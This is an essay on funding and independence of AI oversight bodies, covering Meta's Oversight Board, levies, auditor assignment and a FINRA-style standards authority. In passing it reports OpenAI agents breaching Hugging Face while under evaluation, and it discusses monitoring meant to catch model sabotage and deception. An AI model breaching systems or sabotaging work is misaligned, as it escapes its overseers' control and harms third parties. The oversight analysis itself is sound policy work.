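Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported in April 2026 that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly, signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028, and told members it might pay nothing after that. Staff were expecting layoffs, and Meta was referring fewer cases. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) added that ending all funding was reportedly not Meta's preference. Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* cited a source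 who said that, while the two sides negotiated, Meta had handed over only half of a reduced payment for 2028. Funding is "irrevocable" only once it has reached the trust, so a donor who pays in instalments keeps some leverage until the last payment.

In late May the board's co-chair, Carozza, announced that Meta had secured the board's operations through 2028 (*Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*). The board did not disclose the amount, but MediaPost put it at $13 million, less than half of what Meta had promised for a single year in 2024. Platformer's sources blamed shifting priorities and budget pressure, at a time when Meta was looking for savings to pay for AI infrastructure. None of these reports offers evidence that Meta was punishing the board for its criticism, but staff who fear layoffs have a reason to be cautious whatever the donor's motive.

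Meta's Oversight Board would like to work for other companies too, and one option in the negotiations was for its trust to create a new body that could do so. Meta had so far declined to pursue this option, according to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*. So although Meta cannot reclaim its money, it can apparently slow the board's search for a second funder.

The Oversight Board has begun examining AI without waiting for an agreement. In July 2026 it published a report on whether leading AI models restrict free expression. Bell (2026), in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, described the report as an attempt to extend the board's influence beyond Meta. *Tying Tech to the Mast* (Nossel, 2026), written by a board member, draws on her experience there to assess what oversight of AI companies would require. In October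 the board published an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

Oversight Board members' minimum requirements, set out in Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board*, include irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms, removal of members only for cause, published reasons for each decision, and a duty on the company to respond in public. The advice is sensible, but its authors have an interest in it, since AI companies could become the board's next clients. The board's own history suggests that such a body also needs enough starting capital to operate on the income.

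### A compulsory levy

A levy deals more directly with the risk that companies withdraw their funding. If the law requires every frontier AI company to pay a fee, a company that dislikes a report can't stop paying, and its competitors can't leave it to cover the cost alone. If the companies liable for the fee earned $100 billion a year between them, a levy of only about 0.012% would cover Wallsten's whole budget.

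Companies could sign a contract that commits them to similar payments, but nobody could make them sign or renew it. Making the payments compulsory requires legislation, which can be slow. Britain's Gambling Act 2005 let ministers impose a levy on gambling companies to fund research, prevention and treatment of addiction. For almost twenty years, ministers instead relied on voluntary contributions, and each company decided how much to give. The compulsory levy began in April 2025, at rates from 0.1% to 1.1% of what operators keep from gamblers after paying out winnings. About a fifth of the proceeds goes to research.

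A levy also moves control over funding from the companies to the legislature. Politicians can cut the rate, let the law expire or exempt a favoured firm, and companies can lobby them to do so. Since 1992 American drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products, and no company can stop paying because the agency rejected its drug. But Congress has to renew the arrangement every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates with the industry over its performance goals, such as how quickly it will review applications.

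A levy to fund an AI institute would be harder for companies to undo if it had no expiry date, because they would have to win a vote to change it. If the law expired after five years, they would only have to block its renewal. The law should also send the money straight to the institute, because a government that collects the levy and decides each year how much to pass on can punish an unwelcome report as easily as any donor can.

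Even then, a levy on revenue would give the institute a financial reason to avoid conclusions that might shrink the industry, because its budget would grow with the industry. There are also very few frontier AI companies. If one of them earned half the industry's revenue, half the institute's budget would depend on that company's success, though no longer on its goodwill. A flat fee per company would reduce this dependence, but it would weigh more heavily on smaller firms.

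A levy on companies suits a standards authority or an accreditor better than Wallsten's institute, because legislators who give a body legal powers must also find a way to fund it. They have less reason to tax companies to support fourteen scholars who choose their own topics, and if they did, they would probably want a say in choosing the scholars.

### Caps on each donor's share

An institution can cap contributions in its own rules, without legislation. *Signals in the Noise*, the June 2026 proposal for an international monitoring body, calls for a limit on the share of funding that any funder or geographic cluster can contribute, and for a governance mechanism that can enforce it. It proposes the regional limit because AI safety philanthropy is concentrated in the United States and, to a lesser extent, Britain, and a body that relied on those donors would tend to share their outlook.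 Money from elsewhere, such as from foundations close to Gulf states or to the Chinese technology industry, could bring other conditions.

The proposal does not set a percentage for the cap on each funder's share. It estimates that the body would need about $50 million for its first two or three years, so a 20% cap would require at least five funders, each giving no more than $10 million.

If one of the five leaves, the other four provide all of the remaining money, so at least one of them must provide more than 20%, however they divide it. The body would have to break its own rule when it could least afford to refuse money. A grace period of a year or two to find a replacement would solve this, as long as somebody other than the director decided when it ended.

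Regional caps could do more damage. If a body limited American money to 40% of its funding and the rest of the world offered $15 million, it could accept only $10 million from American donors, even if they were willing to give the other $35 million it needed. It would start with $25 million, half its planned budget. Founders who think the danger is urgent may well prefer a larger body with an American outlook, and it is hard to say they would be wrong.

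Caps also miss support that is not recorded as a donation. The proposal would let AI companies contribute computing power, model access and staff under explicit agreements, but it warns that a body that runs on a company's computers is poorly placed to assess that company. To cover such help, a cap would have to count it at its market price. Even then, it would limit only how much each donor gives, and two donors who each stay under 20% may still want the same changes to the body's work.

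### What the founders decide

Wallsten argues that if the institute has an endowment, AI companies "cannot capture it once created". But he also concludes from McCubbins, Noll and Weingast's work on politicians and agencies that founders have the most influence at the start, through rules that outlast them. The second claim makes the first much less reassuring, because if companies can shape the institute before it opens, they may not need to capture it afterwards.

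The argument may apply even more strongly to donors than to politicians, who can still hold hearings and cut budgets after they create an agency. A donor who makes an irrevocable gift of $250 million gives up every later chance to influence the institute, so a calculating company would put its effort into the charter and the choice of trustees. The endowment would then protect those choices, because nobody could force the institute to change them by withholding money, including people with good reasons to want a change.

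Meta's Oversight Board is some evidence for this. Meta appointed the first trustees and picked the first four co-chairs, who then chose the other founding members together with the company. Meta also decided that the board would mainly review individual posts, which excluded most of how Meta's platforms work and make money. It has never needed to pressure the board to stay away from those subjects. But the board's report on other companies' AI models shows that founders don't control everything.

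Capture of this kind would be very hard to prove. Carpenter and Moss look for a shift in a body's decisions away from the public interest, and an institute whose mandate was harmless from the start never has to shift. Critics would have to compare it with the institute its founders could have created.

Wallsten writes that the institute's structure must constrain its founders' influence before anyone else's, and he suggests ways for outsiders to challenge it. Such challenges would help after the institute opens, but the donors could still choose its first trustees.

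A schedule for replacing the first trustees would go further. If three of nine trustees leave every two years and universities or scientific academies choose their replacements, outsiders will hold six seats after four years. The mandate needs protection too. The charter could make the yearly assessment a permanent duty, list the companies' own governance among its subjects, and require outside consent for any change.

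An institute's founders could settle its charter and appointment rules before asking any AI company for money, and then offer every company the same terms. Some companies might refuse, but the founders would find that out before the institute depended on their money.

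## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

An institution with secure funding can still end up relying on evidence that AI companies control. A standards authority or an accreditor would depend on third-party evaluators, and at present an AI company usually chooses its own evaluator. An evaluator that wants repeat business then has a reason to be lenient, even if the company never asks for leniency, because the company can keep hiring the evaluators whose reports it liked.

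This has mattered more since September 2026, when several AI companies signed the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments that includes bringing in outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would probably gain from strict qualifications, but the omission does mean that two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour.

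### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on this conflict comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant in the study hired and paid a private firm to carry out its audit.

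The court that created the system had tried to limit the conflict of interest. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. These rules evidently failed. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying 24,000 on average. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, warns that careless auditors can undercut careful ones in technology audits too.

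The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, 240 of them kept the old system, while the researchers randomly selected the other 233 for a new one with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool, whatever it reported.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
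- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit on particles in boiler smoke. In the repeat readings, 59% of plants exceeded it. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough for a plant to appear compliant but not so low as to raise suspicion.

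| Share of particle readings at 75–100% of the legal limit | Auditors | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reductions coming from the dirtiest plants. That is a modest change, but the new system affected the plants only through their auditors.

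In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If auditors get a higher fee but nobody checks their work, they can keep the money and still take a side payment from the plant. If somebody checks the work but plants still choose their auditors, auditors can still win business by being known as lenient. Random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

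This reasoning is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Only the accuracy bonus has some separate evidence, because it started a year after the other changes, although that before-and-after comparison was not randomised. A designer who copies only one part, such as the flat fee, therefore can't assume it will deliver any particular share of the 80%.

The central pool also held money raised for the study rather than fees from the plants. The experiment therefore shows what happens when someone with no stake in the result pays the auditor, but not whether an industry would keep paying into such a pool after a few years of accurate reports.

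### Credit ratings

The opposite change happened in the American bond market, where rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Standard & Poor's used to charge the investors who read its ratings, but in 1974 it began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's already did.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings of the same bonds. While investors were paying Standard & Poor's, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it switched to charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, meaning those likely to bring in higher fees or those of lower credit quality.

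The pattern fits the explanation that issuers' money made Standard & Poor's more generous. This was not an experiment, and the agency's earlier ratings may have been too harsh. But if it had decided it was too harsh in general, its ratings should have risen for other bonds too.

Charging the people who use the ratings creates a different conflict. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes a study in which the client's investment position biased participants' ratings, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. AI audits could be biased in a similar way. A business that resells a company's model would want a favourable audit, while an insurer might welcome a harsh one that justified a higher premium.

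### A clearinghouse for AI audits

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would separate AI companies from their auditors, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign auditors to audits. (California lawmakers have also passed a bill to certify independent verifiers by 2028, according to Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*.)

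Suppose the company in the running example joins the clearinghouse. The fee, accreditation and neutral assignment in the audit below come from the Federation's proposal. The amounts and other steps are illustrative, partly borrowed from Gujarat.

1. The company and four others each pay $4 million a year into a pool.
2. The clearinghouse lists the accredited auditors, removes any with ties to the company or its rivals, and picks one of the rest at random.
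3. It pays this auditor a fixed $2 million from the pool, whatever the audit finds.
4. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its own safety framework, and discovers that the chief executive overruled the safety team twice.
5. Another auditor repeats a fifth of the work without seeing the original report.
6. The company has thirty days to point out factual errors and ask for trade secrets to stay out of the report. The clearinghouse decides which requests to accept.
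7. The clearinghouse publishes the report, the company's reply and any disagreement between the auditors.

The company cannot replace the auditor or withhold the auditor's fee, so the auditor has much less to fear than the director whose grant was due in the spring. But the fee is voluntary, so the company can leave before the next audit and shrink the pool by a fifth. The clearinghouse might then start to avoid its most demanding auditors. A company that expects a bad report may never join.

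Founders could reduce this risk by asking companies to commit for five years and pay in advance. The government could also make membership valuable, for example by buying models only from companies the clearinghouse has audited. Without an incentive like that, the clearinghouse would mostly audit companies that expected to do well.

### The audit overseer created after Enron

The Federation's precedent from financial auditing is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Brundage and colleagues also took as their model. Congress created it in 2002, after the auditor Arthur Andersen let Enron, once the fifth-largest company in the United States, manipulate its accounts, as Thomson Reuters' *Former board members speak out against legislative effort to eliminate PCAOB* recounts. Until then, the profession had largely regulated itself. According to the Cato Institute, the PCAOB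 sets standards for audits, inspects auditors' work and disciplines those that fall short.

Companies still hire and pay their own auditors, though, rather than having the PCAOB assign them. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board, testified in favour of mandatory auditor rotation, but Congress did not adopt it. The PCAOB is therefore closer to Gujarat's repeat checks alone than to the full set of Gujarat reforms.

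Inspections still seem to have done some good, even though companies choose their auditors. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shadow SEC Statement No. 5* credits the PCAOB with a significant decline in major deficiencies at the largest audit firms, and says its 2024 inspections covered about 900 audits. The PCAOB collects this evidence itself, so some of the decline could reflect changes in what its inspectors look for.

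In April 2025 a House committee approved a plan to dissolve the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC. Public companies and broker-dealers fund the board, whose budget was nearly $400 million that year, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Audit Watchdog Created After Enron Might Be Dismantled*. The Congressional Budget Office nevertheless estimated that ending the board's fees would reduce federal spending by $3.2 billion from 2027 to 2034, because the board would no longer be spending them. So even when an industry funds a body, legislators who want to abolish it can see a budget saving in doing so.

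By late June the Senate version of the plan had failed, but a House committee was already discussing a bill to return audit oversight to the accountants' own professional association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (Radical Compliance, *DC Dithers Over PCAOB, State AI Laws*, 2025). *The Economic Risks of Dismantling the PCAOB* (Kim, 2026) describes proposals to dismantle the board as still under discussion.

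The PCAOB's leaders are not secure either. The Shadow SEC statement says that the SEC can remove board members "seemingly without cause". The SEC dismissed one chairman in 2021 and asked another chair to resign in 2025. In Thomson Reuters' *Former PCAOB board member calls for sweeping reforms to audit regulator*, former member Ho complains that the chair also serves as chief executive and controls the board's agenda. An administration that wanted to redirect the PCAOB would therefore mainly need to replace the chair.

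The Federation relies on private auditors partly because it expects recent Supreme Court decisions to erode the independence of federal agencies. But its clearinghouse would also be federal, so the same decisions could expose it to political pressure. The clearinghouse would be safer if its chair and chief executive were different people and if other institutions appointed some of its board.

### Evaluators' own rules

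No clearinghouse exists, but evaluators are writing voluntary rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose funding Bak-Coleman traced, published AEF-1 in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. AEF-1 sets the forum's minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. The company being assessed may not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose relevant conflicts, and it fills in a checklist for each evaluation.

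The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators who work inside AI companies should not have other significant business with those companies or accept payment that depends on their findings. It also calls for "funding mechanisms" that give evaluators confidence they will still have money after an unflattering report. A central pool would be one such mechanism.

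But the letter's conditions leave the choice of evaluator to the company. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators for its first embedded evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers them credible partners but thinks the programme falls short of what Sam Altman pledged. OpenAI could still choose four less demanding evaluators next year, provided they met the letter's conditions.

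Bak-Coleman has found several gaps in AEF-1. Its checklist includes a question about whether staff currently work for the company or a direct competitor, but not about whether they recently left or have a job offer. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks contributors about interests from the previous 48 months. When the evaluator METR assessed Anthropic, one member of the team was discussing a job at Anthropic, and METR could still truthfully answer "no" to the checklist question. METR seems to have disclosed the discussions itself, which counts in its favour.

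AEF-1 also does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator. One of OpenAI's four assessors, Goodfire, received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it but could still do the assessment. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the rules of two American heart associations, which let experts with ties to a competing product discuss a recommendation but not vote on it.

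None of this shows that an evaluator softened a report, but the gaps would be easy to close. The forum could copy the 48-month rule and ban job discussions during an evaluation and for a year afterwards.

Transluce, the non-profit evaluator that founded and chairs the forum, goes further in some respects. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* rules out money that would give a funder editorial control or put any subject off limits. The policy allows AI companies to pay for evaluations if both sides disclose it, but says Transluce has not yet done any paid evaluations.

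The policy also discloses that in 2025 Transluce received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, as unrestricted personal donations. It received nothing from the companies themselves. These employees may well want tough evaluations. Miles Brundage says in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) that such people "would love to see more accountability". His auditing non-profit, AVERI, has also taken donations from AI company employees.

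He knows his donors better than outsiders do, but he also needs their money. Disclosure lets readers take this dependence into account but doesn't reduce it. If Anthropic's employees stopped giving, Transluce would lose almost a third of its income. Those employees could support evaluation just as well by giving to a pool that paid several evaluators.

### What carries over from pollution to AI

Gujarat's auditors changed their behaviour when their incentives changed, and AI evaluators probably would too. But AI evaluation is unlikely to be as corrupt now as auditing was in Gujarat. Many AI evaluators are researchers who chose the work because they worry about AI, and they have reputations to protect. A clearinghouse might therefore improve their reports by much less than 80%.

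A scheme that assigned AI evaluators at random would have far fewer to choose from than the audit experiment in Gujarat had. In Gujarat, 34 audit firms were active in the second year, and they offered to do more audits than the experiment needed. The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve members with different specialities. If only four of them could test a model for help with biological weapons, and two of those had ties to the company that made it, the draw would be between the other two, and the company could easily build relationships with both.

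Stricter conflict rules would shrink the pool further, because many people who understand frontier models learned about them by working at AI companies. The heart associations' approach could help, because a recent employee of the company could explain to the evaluation team how its systems work without having any say in the conclusions.

AI evaluations can also cost far more than $900. Stan reports that METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units by which companies bill for model use, and that OpenAI paid for them. A fixed fee that didn't cover such costs would leave evaluators dependent on the company's generosity. The clearinghouse could instead buy the computing and charge it to the pool.

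The repeat readings are the hardest part of Gujarat's system to copy. An engineer can return to the same chimney and measure its particle emissions again. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want are still notoriously difficult to design, and people disagree about which risks matter most. If two evaluators disagree about whether a model would deceive its developers, there may be no accepted way to settle who is right.

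This weakens the deterrent. Suppose an evaluator could gain $1 million from a false report, perhaps through later contracts, and the clearinghouse repeats a fifth of all evaluations. If a repeat always exposes a false report, a penalty of more than $5 million will deter the evaluator. If repeats expose only half of the false reports they check, the penalty has to exceed $10 million. That is more than AVERI hopes to spend in a year, and an honest evaluator with an unusual result would sometimes have to pay it. An accuracy bonus could also backfire, because evaluators would earn more by guessing what the others would report.

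Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests a partial solution, in which evaluators test the developer's specific safety claims. Suppose a company claims that its monitoring catches 95% of sabotage attempts by its models. An evaluator could stage 200 attempts and count the misses. If the claim is true, the monitoring should miss about ten. Thirty misses would be hard to explain as bad luck, and another evaluator could repeat the test. But the company should not be the only one deciding which claims it makes, or it will avoid those that might fail a test.

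Questions about a company's conduct are even easier to answer. Auditors can check company records to see whether a chief executive overruled the safety team, and two auditors with the same documents should reach the same answer. A clearinghouse could begin with audits of conduct and add tests of models as the methods improve.

Government staff could do the repeat checks, so that the few private evaluators would not have to judge one another. Stein (2024) compared nine audit regimes in other industries and found that the best division of work between public and private auditors depends heavily on the industry and the type of audit.

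Someone also has to act on honest reports. Gujarat's regulator had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment, so plants had good reason to reduce their pollution once auditors started reporting it. The White House accord is voluntary, and an AI company that gets a bad audit under it may face little more than embarrassment. Tougher consequences would give companies more reason to change but also, as Laffont and Tirole's model implies, more reason to influence the auditor. A government that plans to attach penalties to AI audits should therefore first stop companies from choosing their auditors.

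## An industry-funded standards authority for frontier AI

The companies that signed the White House accord can choose their own auditors and largely decide what those auditors check. In September 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which could make both decisions instead. It would be a self-regulatory organisation, a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members. American brokers, electricity companies and racehorse owners already have such organisations, each overseen by a federal agency, but no agency would oversee the AI authority.

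### How brokers police themselves

The model for the authority is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), whose predecessor dates from 1939. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms, which fund it through charges on their revenue, registered staff and share trades. With few exceptions, brokers that serve the public must belong, so a firm that resents an inspection cannot stop paying unless it leaves the business.

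FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to Thomas (2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm. The board cannot put a rule into force alone. It sends a proposal to the SEC, which invites public comment and has up to 240 days to approve or reject it. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

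FINRA inspects every firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms every year. A firm that disputes a charge gets a hearing, and can then appeal first within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel its members. Its largest penalty came in 2021, when it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million for misleading customers, among other failings, and ordered the company to repay them about $12.6 million. The fine was about 3% of Robinhood's revenue that year.

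FINRA also publishes brokers' disciplinary records, which is rare in other industries. In a 2019 paper using these records, the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7% of financial advisers had a history of misconduct. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did were working in the industry again within a year, even though their records were public.

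The worst episode in its history involved its predecessor, which owned the Nasdaq stock market. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz studied Nasdaq dealers' price quotes. Prices could move in eighths of a dollar, but they found that for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares, dealers almost never quoted an odd number of eighths. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, which raised customers' trading costs. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the association had failed to police the dealers, who had too much influence over it. In the settlement, the association agreed to give at least half of its board seats to people from outside the industry and to spend another $100 million on enforcement.

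That comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture than anything in the five histories of mixed funding. The dealers were rivals, but all profited from wide gaps, so none had a reason to report the others. Two academics noticed the problem because the prices were public.

FINRA also missed two of the largest frauds in American history. Bernard Madoff, who had sat on its predecessor's board, ran a Ziponzi scheme that collapsed in December 2008 with about $65 billion in fictitious balances. Inspectors visited his brokerage regularly, but he ran the fraud through an investment advisory business outside their jurisdiction. Allen Stanford sold about $7 billion of bogus certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua. A committee of FINRA's board found in 2009 that at least five sources had warned about the certificates between 2003 and 2005, and that staff hesitated partly because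 they doubted the certificates were legally securities.

These cases are weak evidence against self-regulation, because the SEC also missed both frauds, despite years of detailed complaints about Madoff. But in both cases, the fraud was just outside what FINRA thought it was allowed to inspect, and an AI authority could easily have the same weakness. If it tests models only before release, it will not see what companies do with models they keep for themselves. The OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was still evaluating them.

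### The supervised watchdog that stalled

Demand for an AI version of FINRA grew after the US government intervened against particular models in June 2026. Export controls led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 temporarily, and OpenAI changed its Sol model at the government's request. Both companies considered the interventions excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions after informal negotiations, which produced no rule for future cases.

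On 14 July, Demis Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a standards body under federal oversight, funded mostly by industry. At first, companies would voluntarily share their most capable models with it for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry. Hassabis also called for a more systematic approach to regulation in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

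Hassabis wants the tests updated perhaps every quarter. Under FINRA's procedure, two more updates could be due before the SEC ruled on the first. An AI body would therefore need faster approval for technical changes than for rules about who may sell a model.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic broadly agreed with Hassabis on outside testing and on a body that could restrict dangerous systems. Stigler would have expected industry leaders to ask for a regulator they could shape. But officials had also just delayed two products without clear rules, which might lead even a company with no wish to capture a regulator to want one.

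Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft a similar plan. The proposed regulator would report to the SEC and give both Wall Street and the AI companies a larger role in setting standards. It was unclear how the regulator would be funded.

According to the American outlet The Information, the White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new AI regulation. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. The fullest account of these events is *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, in which the Chinese journalist 李 summarises The Information's reporting.

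The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had begun their discussions before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed the joint work. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

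The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how companies should keep their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself, which the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does. Stan adds that nobody has set out the authority's enforcement powers.

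The names under discussion show how small this field is. Candidates for the senior posts included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and two former White House technology officials. The possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano were presumably suggested because they know the subject very well. But if they took the posts and kept their current roles, Barnes would advise the body that certifies METR and its competitors, and Christiano would help set standards for OpenAI, which his foundation partly owns.

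### The accord, Congress and California

By early December 2026 the authority had apparently not launched, and the accord was moving faster. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the accord's six signatories accepted on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to hire its auditor, form an internal safety team and publish a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline for completing any of their work.

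If the authority opens in 2027, the companies that founded it will already have hired auditors, and refusing to certify one of those auditors would embarrass the company that chose it. The authority could reduce this problem by publishing its criteria before it looks at any applicant.

The two arrangements also cover different companies. Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the accord but are not among the authority's three founders, and Meta would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, according to 李's summary. Companies that opposed a regulator perhaps found the accord easy to sign because it lets them pick the auditor. That may change, since the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

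Legislators could overtake both. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two bills that members of the House of Representatives outlined on 19 November, the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. The revised FRONTIER Act would set a federal minimum for AI law and add a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself. In the Senate, John Thune wants an office that could block a model's release.

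California may act sooner than Congress. In November, a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state place independent monitors in AI companies and gain the power to order emergency shutdowns. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to start working on the recommendations with the legislature in January. If California enacts them, companies will have a reason to make the authority's standards strict enough that the state accepts meeting them as proof of compliance. They will also have a reason to lobby for a national law that adopts the authority's standards instead.

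### A supervisor who answers to the president

A federal supervisor could make the authority's rules binding, but it would also give the president a way to control them. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, except at the Federal Reserve. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, concludes that the White House would control any AI agency. He wrote days after President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

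Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, would instead model the authority on accounting's international standard-setter. Professional bodies founded it as a committee in 1973 and ran it themselves for a quarter of a century. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's standards until it reformed. In 2001 the committee became a board of full-time members who gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a separate foundation. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the foundation's governing body, but not the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

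This attractive precedent shows that a standards body can outgrow the industry that started it. But the club reformed because a public regulator with something to offer told it to, and the authority's founders face no such demand today. The reforms also didn't keep politics out. In October 2008, with banks failing, European governments threatened to override the board's rules. Within days, the board skipped its usual public consultation and let banks reclassify some assets to avoid reporting losses.

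Thomas would accept a supervisor and rely on the authority's own board to resist the president. Only the board could remove its members, and they would serve staggered terms of more than four years. The supervisor could veto new members, approve the budget and impose a rule if the authority failed to produce an adequate one by a deadline. Thomas would limit these powers by requiring public comment, written reasons and review by the courts. These protections would slow a hostile president, but a president who can withhold approval of the budget could still put pressure on the authority without dismissing anyone.

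His board would have two or three more independent members than industry members, and a new independent member would need majority support from both groups. On a board of 22 with FINRA's split, ten united industry members would need only one independent member to join them to tie the vote and block a rule. If the authority proposed barring chief executives from overruling a safety team without telling the company's board, the companies could defeat the rule without corrupting anyone if their representatives had, years earlier, voted for the more accommodating of two respectable candidates for an independent seat.

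The Constitution limits how independent the authority can be of government supervision. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, argues that this form of self-regulation has "recurring failure modes and constitutional barriers" that its supporters may not fully acknowledge (quoted in Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026). According to a Cato Institute commentary, the main difficulty is that Congress cannot give a private body coercive power without government supervision. The more power the body has over unwilling companies, the more closely officials must supervise it, and the more it will acquire the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

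Government oversight of FINRA and its predecessor has grown since the 1930s, when SEC chairman William O. Douglas said that government would keep a shotgun behind the door and hoped never to use it. After self-regulation fell short, Congress in 1975 gave the SEC much more control over self-regulators' rules and punishments. In a recent case brought by Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel the firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

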